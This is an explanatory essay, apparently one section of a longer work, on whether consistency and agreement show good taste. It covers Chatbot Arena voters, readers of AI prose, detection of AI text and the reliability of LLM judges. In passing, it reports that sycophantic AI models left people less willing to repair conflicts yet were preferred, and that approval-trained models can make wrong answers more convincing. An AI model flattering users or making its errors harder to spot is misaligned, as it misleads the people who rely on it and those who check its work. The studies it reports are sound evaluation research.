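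For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1 per cent over the whole period. Most of the votes were on pairs that the site used for only a few months, so this trend is pieced together from many short, overlapping runs. Fourteen pairs met at least 50 times in each of 2023 and 2024, so we can compare those two years directly. The share rose in all 14, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. If rises and falls were equally likely and the pairs were independent, all 14 would rise about once in 16,000 tries. But the pairs share models and voters, so they are not independent.

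The models on the site were improving quickly. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78 per cent against a typical one from May 2023. Yet people rejected both answers in 19.4 per cent of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024.

The voters' ranking of the models changed much less. When they did pick an answer, they picked the stronger model's about two-thirds of the time, and that share had no trend in 2024 (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). In the first months, when there were few votes and few models, it fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level, and from December 2023 it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level.

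### A threshold for "good enough"

Chen and colleagues explain the two kinds of verdict with a simple model. Each voter has a threshold r, the lowest quality they will accept, and sees the answers as having qualities a and b:

vote "both are bad" if the larger of a and b is below r; otherwise vote for the better answer

Suppose a voter rates two answers 5 and 6 out of ten. The voter picks the second answer if the threshold is 5.5 but rejects both if it is 6.5, although the second still looks better. If the quality of the better answer follows a normal curve, the rise from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent in the 14 pairs corresponds to a threshold about 0.3 standard deviations higher.

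The model allows for two other causes. Voters may read more closely and notice more faults, which lowers a and b. Or the answers themselves may have become worse, because people asked harder questions or because the site or the companies changed something.

The researchers tested the outside causes at length. Adjusting for the question's language, its difficulty and whether it involved code or mathematics reduced the trend only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. On easy English questions with no follow-up, the trend was 1.30. But the researchers did not have the text of the questions or answers, so they could not compare verdicts on identical questions. They calculate that unrecorded features of the questions, if they mattered as much as the recorded ones, could cancel the trend only if all the features together explained 23 per cent of the variation in votes. The recorded features explain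 about 2 per cent.

A company can also run an unchanged model with different settings, such as a new limit on answer length. Of the 40 models the researchers checked, only eight gave answers of stable length. Answers from Llama 3 70B, a downloadable model, grew by about 6 per cent a month even though the model itself was fixed, so either its settings or the questions must have changed. When both models in a pair gave answers of stable length, "both are bad" votes still rose by 1.16 points a month.

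Programmers altered the voting page 56 times during the study. Counting only change between alterations, the trend was 1.03 points a month. Votes jumped around some of the larger alterations, but by no more on average than around dates the researchers picked for comparison. Across all 28 versions of the analysis, the trend ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month.

None of these checks could exclude every outside cause, but together they make it unlikely that the questions, settings or page explain most of the change, so the voters probably changed.

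### The same voters, or the same addresses

A site's voters can become harsher as a group without any individual becoming harsher, if enthusiasts come first and sceptics later. Chen and colleagues therefore followed individual voters. Among 24,508 people who voted over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month, after controlling for each voter's general harshness and the pair of models. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate is based on only 11,642 votes.

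The site derived each voter's identifier from the network address the vote came from, and hundreds of people at a university or office may share one address. Newcomers were harsher than earlier arrivals, so if the people behind an address keep changing, it will seem to become harsher even if none of them does. Leaving out the busiest 1 per cent of identifiers, which probably include many shared addresses, hardly changed the trend (1.83 points). This makes turnover a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, since a family or a small office can share an address without voting often.

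For each month later that a voter arrived, the chance that the first vote from their address rejected both answers rose by 1.25 percentage points. Some of these people had probably voted before from another address, but many must have been new, and they can't have learned their standards from voting on the site. They may have used better chatbots elsewhere, or read that chatbots were disappointing. That last explanation would be closer to conditioning by prestige, though with a bad reputation instead of a good one.

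The strength of the models in a voter's previous comparison had almost no effect on how harshly they judged the next one. Chen and colleagues think this fits *adaptation-level theory*, in which people judge a thing against a standard formed from everything similar they have encountered, so one more example barely changes it.

### Removing the drift

Because the harshness was common to most models, the researchers could estimate it on some pairs and subtract it from others. They took 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each one, they worked out how much harsher voters had become from month to month on pairs that did not include it:

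adjusted share = model's own "both are bad" share − that month's shift on the other models' pairs

Before the adjustment, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting worse, and the average drift across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the adjustment, the average was 0.19 points, so the other models' pairs accounted for about 86 per cent of the drift. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

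Subtracting the common shift is a useful way to find out whether one product has declined. It does not show why everyone's verdicts moved, because it would also remove the effects of a general move towards harder questions and of real learning. If voters had learned to spot invented facts, for example, the adjustment would remove the effect of that skill as if it were an error. Chen and colleagues advise platforms to report both the raw and the adjusted results.

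### A higher bar or a closer look?

Whether the voters' taste became more cultivated depends on which part of the threshold model changed. A voter whose threshold rises expects more of an answer but sees nothing new in it. A voter who reads more closely notices faults that were there all along, which is nearer to what Ines did with her wines. Both changes produce more "both are bad" votes, so harsher verdicts alone are poor evidence of cultivation.

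Signal detection analysis separates a stricter threshold from a better ability to see faults, if the tester knows which answers contain a fault. In an invented example, a voter at first rejects 10 per cent of sound answers and 40 per cent of faulty ones. If only the threshold rises, the voter might later reject 20 per cent of sound answers and 57 per cent of faulty ones, and d-prime, which measures how well the voter distinguishes the two kinds of answer, would stay at about 1.0. If the voter learns to see the faults, the rejection rates might become 10 and 57 per cent, and d-prime would rise to about 1.5. Chen and colleagues propose using answers with known flaws for this purpose, and also an experiment in which people use stronger or weaker AI systems and then rate the same saved answers.

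If voters had become more discerning, they should have picked the stronger model more often, but the ranking stayed flat. Chen and colleagues did not test whether voters improved, so the following is an inference from their figures. Suppose that the stronger model always gives the better answer and loses only because voters make random errors. Winning two-thirds of the time then implies that the gap in quality is about 0.43 times the voters' typical error. Given the uncertainty in the 2024 figures, the stronger model's share could have risen by at most 1.9 points, which would correspond to voters' errors shrinking by about 11 per cent. On these assumptions, voters did not become much more accurate.

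But the assumptions are doubtful, because weaker models sometimes give the better answer, and a more discerning voter would then vote against the stronger model too. The researchers also calculated each model's strength from the site's own votes, so someone who noticed mistakes that most voters missed might well vote against the higher-ranked model more often. And closer reading can reveal faults that both answers share, such as the same invented reference, which is a reason to reject both but doesn't change which is better. The flat ranking is therefore evidence against a large general gain in voters' accuracy, but only weak evidence against their having become better at noticing particular faults.

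### Trained readers and AI prose

Arena's voters say little about themselves, so we can't compare experts with beginners using its votes. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) made that comparison for literary prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing, and 516 general readers with college degrees.

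The 28 writers first imitated 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. For each author, they got 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of what to write about. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, got the same instructions. Readers then chose the better written of two unlabeled passages, one human and one AI. In a separate task, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the closer imitation. The 28 writers also served as trained readers but never judged their own work.

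The researchers then *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of one author at a time. They did this for 30 living authors and repeated the comparisons.

The reported odds ratios make the preferences look larger than they are. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Because readers choose between two passages, these odds are reciprocals, so the ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that trained readers chose the AI passage about 27 per cent of the time, not 13 per cent or less. The table converts the ratios to percentages in this way. The kappa figures use a version of the statistic for more than two judges.

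| Readers | AI text | Odds ratio for quality | Chose AI for quality | Kappa for quality | Chose AI for style | Kappa for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 trained | Prompted | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 29% | 0.58 |
| 516 general | Prompted | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 51% | 0.10 |
| 28 trained | Fine-tuned | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 74% | 0.54 |
| 516 general | Fine-tuned | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 | 80% | 0.26 |

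Trained readers mostly rejected prompted AI prose, while general readers slightly preferred it. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's passages, with general readers preferring them by a wider margin.

The second set of results differs from the first in more than the training. It covers 30 authors instead of 50 and only one of the three models. It also contains 30 AI passages, each compared with three human passages, so a few very good or very bad AI passages could have noticeably affected the results.

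### What the reversal does to the markers

Trained readers could still discriminate between passages when their preference switched between human and AI writing. If we convert kappa to simple agreement by adding back the agreement expected by chance, two trained readers agreed about quality on roughly 77 per cent of the prompted pairs and 84 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. General readers agreed on about 55 per cent of the prompted pairs, where chance alone would give 51. Trained readers were therefore responding to something in the passages in both cases.

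The readers' agreement is harder to interpret. It rose for quality but fell slightly for style, and the researchers did not use the same pairs in both rounds, so we can't say that fine-tuning made readers more unanimous. They also came from a few American writing programmes, so shared schooling may explain some of their agreement, as it may for wine judges. A model fine-tuned on the books of admired authors may produce what such readers learned to like as students.

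The general readers may have agreed little because they guessed, or because some of them have firm private tastes, such as a liking for simple sentences, that the others don't share. Separating private taste from noise would have required blind replicates, but nobody judged the same pair twice. The study therefore did not measure how stable either group's judgments were.

The reversal affects resistance to extrinsic cues more than any other marker. The passages had no labels, but their style could reveal who wrote them. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted AI passages and only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers were less likely to choose a prompted AI passage when its Pangram score was higher. Clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of that association, and almost none after fine-tuning.

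Trained readers may have rejected the AI's passages because they dislike clichés, which are a fault in anyone's prose. Or they may have recognised the AI by its clichés and marked it down for being an AI, as Nguyen and Durner's experts seem to have guessed that an oaky white wine was red. The fine-tuned results help a little to separate these explanations. Readers who objected only to AI authorship should have had no preference once the AI was unrecognisable, but trained readers chose its passages for quality 58 per cent of the time (uncertainty range roughly 52 to 64 per cent). Prejudice could explain the earlier rejection but not this preference.

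*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) continues this work, adding 131 new general readers and counting the majority verdict on each pair. It seems to reuse the same trained readers' judgments, so it is not an independent replication. Trained readers preferred the human passage in 82.7 per cent of the prompted pairs and the AI passage in about 62 per cent of the fine-tuned pairs. General readers preferred the AI passage in both cases, in 56 per cent of the prompted pairs and 69 per cent of the fine-tuned pairs.

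It also reports the reasons readers gave. General readers often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. Trained readers wrote more, quoted more and discussed how the narrator's viewpoint or an image produced an effect. We would expect such reasons from people with cultivated taste, but they are weak evidence of it, because the shoppers in the stockings study also gave reasons that did not explain their choices.

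The researchers then interviewed 21 of the writers and told them they had preferred AI prose. One had looked "primarily for just readability" and wondered whether that had been a mistake. Another was "pretty horrified". Several said they no longer trusted themselves to recognise good writing, and some began to value writing for the process and the writer's intention instead of the finished text.

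This is the most direct sign in these studies that AI output changed a judge's standards, but the method probably exaggerated it. Before the interview, each writer got 15 examples in which the AI had won, ten of them against the writer's own passage. These readers had rejected most of the prompted AI prose, so a writer who sees only defeats will feel more outclassed than the full results justify. The interviewers also didn't ask the writers to judge new pairs, so we don't know whether their verdicts changed along with their confidence.

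### Learning to recognise AI text

Recognising AI writing is a different skill from judging its quality, but it is easy to test because the right answer is known. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to label English non-fiction articles as human or AI-written. Each of the five rounds had 60 articles. Half were written by AI, each with the same headline as one of the human articles. Participants got no feedback on whether their answers were right.

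In the first round, four people who did not use chatbots for writing identified 57 per cent of the AI articles but also labelled about half of the human ones as AI. Five people who often used chatbots for writing or editing identified 93 per cent of the AI articles and mislabelled about 3 per cent of the human ones. Using these average rates, d-prime was about 0.1 for the first group and 3.3 for the second. The first group was nearly as confident as the second (4.0 against 4.4 on a five-point scale), so confidence was a poor guide to ability. Over all five rounds, a majority vote of the five frequent users misclassified one of 300 articles.

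This looks like perceptual learning, since nobody trained these people for the test. They may have learned from exposure alone, as people did with the Gibsons' scribbles, although someone who edits a chatbot's drafts every day knows which drafts are the chatbot's and so has something like an answer key. Their skill also carried over to unfamiliar material better than the beer tasters' did. Three users who had never worked with Claude caught at least 97 per cent of its articles, and four of the five could recognise text from o1-Pro, a model released during the study.

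The result comes from only five people. The researchers found one excellent detector among their first five recruits, then looked for four more people with a similar background. All four did well, which is good evidence that such a background predicts the skill. But selection may explain some of the result, since people with a sharp ear for prose may be more likely to take up editing.

A randomized experiment shows that people can at least learn to tell AI text from human text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and chose the one they thought was human. Half the participants learned after each pair whether they were right. They became more accurate and better at knowing when they were likely to be wrong. People who got no feedback made most of their mistakes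 when they felt most certain. Feedback mattered, perhaps because 17 pairs are too few to learn much from by exposure alone.

Without such experience, most people probably can't tell AI text from human text. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that participants rated news texts from six language models as no more machine-like than human-written ones. Its sample is unclear because it reports 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people who each judged at least five texts, which would require at least 5,270 judgments. Its result still agrees with Russell's for inexperienced readers.

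The frequent users' explanations show what they had learned to notice. About half mentioned vocabulary, such as "crucial" or "testament", and a quarter mentioned originality. Only one user noticed the names in the articles. Emily or Sarah appeared in 63 per cent of the GPT-4o articles and 70 per cent of the Claude ones. These names are an excellent clue to AI authorship, but they have no bearing on whether an article is good. Another user treated informal language as a sign of human authorship and caught 17 per cent of o1-Pro's articles. When the researchers told o1-Pro to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, that user caught none.

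A judge with long experience of AI text can usually recognise it without a label. If two such judges reject a passage, a tester can't easily tell whether they saw a fault in the writing or only recognised an AI. Authorship labels moved people's choices by about 14 points in Haverals and Martin's experiment, and an expert can infer authorship from the text. A tester could ask each judge to guess the author after giving a verdict, then compare verdicts on passages where the guess was wrong.

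### Taking over an AI's bias

People can also absorb an AI's mistakes. In experiments published by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot in 2024, people judged whether groups of faces were, on average, happier or sadder. They had a slight tendency to answer "sadder", and an algorithm trained on their answers had a much stronger one. New participants then gave their own answer before seeing the algorithm's, and these initial answers gradually shifted towards "sadder" too. Exchanging answers with another person did not have this effect.

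In a related task, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate. The same kind of exposure can improve or damage a person's judgment, depending on how accurate the AI is. The researchers could tell which had happened because they knew the average expression of the faces. Judgments of a poem or a chatbot's advice often have no known correct answer, and a person who has absorbed an AI's preference for something may feel, as Robert does about Barolo, that they have simply learned to appreciate it.

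There is also evidence that training an AI on people's approval can make its wrong answers more convincing, so the people who check them make more mistakes.

Absorbed biases could mislead anyone who relies on agreement or stability as a sign of cultivated taste. Suppose that twenty editors all use the same writing assistant and come to like its habit of ending every paragraph with an uplifting sentence. They would agree with one another more than before, and each would probably judge a text more consistently when shown it again without recognising it, even though their judgment had got worse.

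## Do stability and agreement show that an automated judge is sound?

An automated judge is a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. A developer gives it the question, the answer or answers, and often a list of criteria. Developers use such judges because people are slower and cost more. Twenty editors who share a writing assistant could all read and write before they started using it, but an automated judge has no standards from before its training.

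An automated judge's standards come from its training text and from ratings of its answers in later training. Other models write some of those ratings. The open judge Prometheus, for example, learned to grade from feedback that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote. Such a judge is therefore an extreme case of an AI-shaped evaluator, and it may share its standards with the systems it grades.

An automated judge's stability is easy to test because a model normally keeps no memory between requests. Every repeat is therefore a blind replicate, even of a novel that a human reader would recognise from the first page. Developers can also control how random a model's output is, through a setting called *temperature*. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites research in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 per cent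 at temperature 1. A developer can thus make a judge more stable than Hodgson's wine judges ever were just by lowering the temperature. This works for bad judges as well as good ones, so high stability is very weak evidence that a judge is sound.

### Favouring the first answer

Suppose a judge is asked to compare two summaries and always picks the one that comes first. If someone repeats the request with the summaries in the same order, the verdict is the same, so the judge's test-retest reliability is perfect even though it has not compared the summaries. This is *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the order. Some wine tasters have a similar bias towards the first wine of a series.

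Norman and colleagues tested 21 models as judges in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position equally often:

position bias = |share of verdicts for the answer in first position − 0.5|

Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, at 0.992, but its position bias was 0.192, or 19 percentage points away from an even split. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. These were the only two of the 16 judges with reliability above 0.95 and bias above 0.10, so most stable judges were not severely biased. Still, a tester who ranked the judges only by stability would have put Qwen 3 8B first.

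Larger and newer models tend to be less biased by the order in which they see the answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested models on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32 per cent of the verdicts of the smallest model tested and 14.7 per cent of those of MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model.

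A better repeat test would swap the order of the two items each time, so that a bias toward one position would make the judge's verdicts inconsistent. Wine competitions can detect a preference for early glasses in the same way, by pouring the same wine at different points in a tasting.

Judges also ranked differently depending on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record whether an answer is objectively correct. Part of this is noise, because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51, so small differences moved a judge several places. On JudgeBench, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top five on both tests and on a third.

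Norman and colleagues also warn that simple agreement can make judges look more reliable than they are, since about 85 per cent agreement on MT-Bench corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason, cannot explain the whole gap, because with three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one in three, 85 per cent would give a kappa of 0.78. Their percentage leaves out pairs that people had called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them, so judges' trouble with ties may account for much of the rest.

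### Agreeing with each other more than with people

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write legal assessments of 22 recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, assessing each case under three sets of instructions. Three senior law students and three leading language models then rated how thoroughly the assessments covered each of the four steps of the Court's test. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's *alpha*, which is related to kappa and works for several raters and ordered scales. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

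The three models agreed with one another more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 compared with 0.09. Yet each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent with a pattern they share, not with human judgment.

The students' low agreement also makes their ratings a weaker standard for testing the models. They gave most steps a 4 or a 5 and were within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time, which left little variation to agree about. If we treat alpha as an intraclass correlation, the average of three students has a reliability of about 0.23. Even a judge that matched the students' shared opinion exactly would then correlate with their average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. GPT-5.5, the closest of the three models, reached 0.33, roughly two-thirds of that maximum.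 The models also agreed little with one another on how concise the assessments were, with an alpha of 0.08 compared with the students' 0.11.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a similar gap using a much more reliable standard for comparison. Nine people and two small, locally run models scored 300 answers from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, on a scale from 0 to 100. The people's scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, far above the 0.34 that Ashton found for wine judges, perhaps because many of GPT-2's answers were obviously bad.

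Each judge scored every answer three times. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores all three times for 97.3 per cent of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B for 92.3 per cent, but their correlations with the human average were only 0.275 and 0.340. Llama, the more consistent judge, was less accurate and scored answers 23 points too high on average.

The two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.53. If the models had shared only the quality that people recognised, the earlier formula for agreement would give a correlation of 0.275 × 0.340, or about 0.09. They must therefore have shared something else, such as a bias towards confident wording, but we cannot tell from the scores what it was. Both are small models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest judges now in use.

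Shared errors also limit how much a panel can improve on a single judge. If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority vote would be right 78 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, but only about 70 per cent if their errors correlated at 0.8. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated votes from one judge on LLMBar. Taking five votes from the smallest judge raised its accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. Panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

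### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Chen, Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one that studied Chatbot Arena's voters, propose testing a judge with altered items. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) they report two scores together:

invariance = share of harmless changes after which the verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of meaningful changes after which the verdict changes

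A judge that gives every item the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has the reverse. Averaging the two scores would give both judges 0.5, so the researchers keep them separate.

They applied the method to scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a technique may improve forecasts in one river basin. Changing "one river basin" to "all river basins" widens the claim's scope, and changing "may improve" to "substantially improves" makes it stronger. Either change should affect a verdict on whether the claim is justified, but reordering the clauses, changing the formatting or using a more formal style should not.

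The researchers used one model to make each edit and a model from a different family to check that only the intended feature had changed. Three people then saw the original and edited sentences in random order, without knowing which was which, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. An edit counted only if most of them confirmed the intended effect, so the test did more than compare one model's opinion with another's. The automated judges came from model families that had not made or checked the edits.

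The annotators confirmed 246 of 288 meaningful edits. They also found that some edits meant to be harmless were not. The generating model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which adds a claim. The researchers stopped it from adding such phrases, but the annotators still disagreed about two kinds of lengthening, so the study excluded both.

Each of seven judges then graded the sentences, and the researchers chose the cut-off between verdicts so that each judge kept its verdict after at least 90 per cent of harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5 per cent of harmless edits (invariance) but detected only 31.9 per cent of meaningful changes (sensitivity). Claude Haiku 4.5 detected the most, at 56.1 per cent, and Llama 4 Scout the fewest, at 9.3 per cent. All seven detected changes of scope more often than changes of strength, though for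 some the difference was tiny. The judges detected the removal of a hedge such as "may" least often, at 21.0 per cent.

These judges did detect some changes in meaning. If they had changed their verdicts at random, sensitivity would have been about 0.055, the rate at which harmless edits changed them. If we count changed verdicts as hits after meaningful edits and as false alarms after harmless ones, the averages give a d-prime of about 1.1. Most of the judges were small, cheap models, and the test covered only one kind of fault. Some may also have detected a change without moving their grade enough to cross the cut-off.

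Like the CWS index, the pair of scores rewards both consistency and discrimination. The table shows what it adds.

| | CWS index | Invariance and sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Test of consistency | The same item again | The item after a change that should not matter |
| Test of discrimination | Any difference between items | A change that should matter |
| Who decides what matters | Nobody | Human annotators |
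| Result | One ratio | Two scores, reported together |

Measuring both invariance and sensitivity would reveal the error of Robert, who had an index of 217 because he rewarded the smell of vanilla. If the annotators ruled oak irrelevant, adding oak chips to a wine would count as a harmless change, and Robert's higher score would lower his invariance. If an experimenter added a fault but left the smell of vanilla intact, Robert's unchanged verdict would lower his sensitivity. The two measures also work for a model that repeats its scores exactly, while the CWS index does not. But the annotators have to agree about what matters, as they mostly did for claims that go beyond their evidence.

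### Statistics that measure the test instead of the judge

Developers have also used statistics from *classical test theory*, which treats each score as a true value plus an error. Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that three of these statistics can seem to describe the judge when they actually describe the test items.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten points, and the answers were built so that the correct verdict on every point was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which points each answer contained. One answer about refrigerators contained five of its ten points, but the judge credited it with six, including an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned. The judge gave usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on 4.7 per cent of the points. The table compares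 its results with those of a perfect scorer. An answer passes if it has at least five points.

| Statistic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Correct pass or fail decisions | 0.928 | 1 |

The *KR-20* coefficient measures whether an answer that contains one point on a checklist is likely to contain others. It depends heavily on how much the answers differ. If every answer contains about half the points, even a perfect scorer gets a KR-20 near 0. In Zhu's simulations, the same judge error rate gave values from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on the spread of the answers. Zhu criticises a paper for treating a different reliability figure below 0.7 as a sign that a model cannot serve as a judge, because that figure also depends on the spread.

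The *dependability index* compares how far the answers' true scores lie from the pass mark with how far their observed scores do. It runs from 0 to 1, so readers can easily mistake it for the probability of a correct decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an index of 0.6 but was right 93 per cent of the time.

*Livingston–Lewis accuracy* estimates whether an answer would get the same result if the checklist used a different sample of points. Suppose an answer contains five of the ten listed points and passes. With ten other points on the same subject, it might have contained only four and failed. This uncertainty comes from the choice of points, so it would remain even if the judge made no mistakes.

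Zhu advises computing each statistic on verdicts known to be correct and reporting the result beside the judge's. Error rates measure a judge's soundness more directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 credited answers with 10.4 per cent of the points they lacked and rejected only 0.1 per cent of the points they contained, so it would let too many answers pass.

### Where automated judges do well

Automated judges do best when the answer can be checked. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the correct verdicts at a kappa of 0.875, and the kappa for OpenAI's flagship models rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o in 2024 to 0.606 for GPT-5.4 in 2026. Norman and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4, so those models may do better in normal use. They also found almost no preference for longer answers, though earlier research had reported a substantial one. Newer models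 have appeared since.

Other studies in this section also report some results that favour the judges. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, Zhu's judge got 90 to 96 per cent of pass-or-fail decisions right, depending on the pass mark. Even Tiwari's small models correlated with people at 0.59 and 0.68 on factual questions, though at no more than 0.16 on writing. Yang and colleagues report that the best judge got 90 per cent of LLMBar's pairs right.

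Where no answer is certain, people's agreement with one another is a fair standard for an automated judge. On a set of technical questions, the best judge in Yang's study had a kappa of 0.620 with the human labels, while people had 0.562 with one another. On another set, PandaLM, the best judge reached 0.753 and people reached 0.920. A model can therefore replace a human rater as well as a second person can on some material, but it does clearly worse on other material.

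An automated judge can agree with people because both share a superficial preference. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs on features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters, and the best one matched 67.4 per cent of the human votes on MT-Bench, where guessing would match half. A judge with similar agreement might be no better at recognising quality than such a program.

Ranking systems can require less accuracy than rating individual cases. In the human-rights study, the models ranked the three sets of instructions in the same order as the students did, for both thoroughness and conciseness, despite the weak correlations on individual ratings. Averaging over many cases cancels random errors, and a judge that overrates every system equally can still rank them correctly. The models also matched the students on 96 to 98 per cent of decisions about whether a step was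 present, but nearly every step was present, so a judge that marked them all as present would have done about as well.

An unchanged judge is also useful for comparisons over time, because its standards will not rise as those of Chatbot Arena's voters apparently did. Developers have to keep a frozen copy, since replacing the judge can change the results even if the new one is larger. In Yang's study, going from the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46 to 68 per cent but lowered exact agreement with human labels on the technical questions from 60 to 53 per cent.

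## Could these markers audit evaluators shaped by AI?

Suppose a company employs 20 people to score the answers of one AI assistant, and after a year they approve of more of its answers than at first. The assistant may have improved, or the raters may have learned to see merit they used to miss. But they may also have come to like its style, such as neat headings and confident summaries, as Robert came to like vanilla. People can like a style that does them no good. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Cheng et al., 2026) reports that flattering AI models made people less willing to repair a conflict, yet people trusted and preferred those models.

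Asking the raters why they approve would settle as little as asking Robert about Barolo. An audit could test them for the markers instead. Researchers have tried most parts of the audit proposed here, but separately and usually on other kinds of judge.

### What to collect before the year begins

Before the raters have seen much of the assistant, the company could ask them to judge about 200 saved questions and answers. A year later, it could mix the same items into their ordinary work. Voters on Chatbot Arena came close to this test because they judged unchanged models, but they asked new questions each time. Chen and colleagues, who analysed those votes, recommend saved questions and answers as a stricter reference. They also recommend asking separately which answer is better and whether it is acceptable. A rater who has only become more lenient will accept more answers but still rank them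 in the same order.

Some verdicts would have changed within a week, so the company needs blind repeat judgments at both the start and the end of the year. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If each choice were between two answers, someone who picks their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time would repeat their choice at that rate. The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) saw repeated pairs with the order of the answers reversed, which also exposes position bias. They also saw 48 pairs that contained the same answer twice, and gave 46 of them the top score for similarity. Such pairs are an easy way to check that a rater is paying attention.

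Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should run such checks before training an AI on people's ratings, because people often answer without a settled opinion. They also warn that a consistent rater may be judging the wrong thing. For example, one rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another may consistently take it to mean emotionally supportive.

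Removing inconsistent raters can also change a panel's verdicts. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They think the remaining ratings are more meaningful. But if the raters who have absorbed an assistant's taste are also the most consistent, a company that keeps only consistent raters will favour people who share that taste.

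### A panel without the assistant

Raters' standards may change during the year because of better chatbots at home or a new scoring guide. To measure this, the audit needs a comparison panel, people who do similar work without the assistant, for example by scoring answers that people wrote. The *difference-in-differences* subtracts the comparison panel's change from the exposed panel's:

effect of exposure = (exposed panel after − exposed panel before) − (comparison panel after − comparison panel before)

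This assumes that both panels would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. The company can make that more likely by assigning people to the panels at random.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports figures that fit this formula, though from a short experiment rather than a year. The share of groups of faces that people called "sadder" rose from 49.9 to 56.3 per cent among those who saw a biased algorithm's answers, and from 50.6 to 51.5 per cent among those who saw other people's answers. The difference-in-differences is about 5.5 points. This measures the effect of seeing the algorithm's answers compared with seeing other people's, not compared with working alone.

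Two medical studies show the problem with not having such a panel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without the tool in the three months after. The tool may have weakened their skill, but a change in the patients or the season could also explain the drop.

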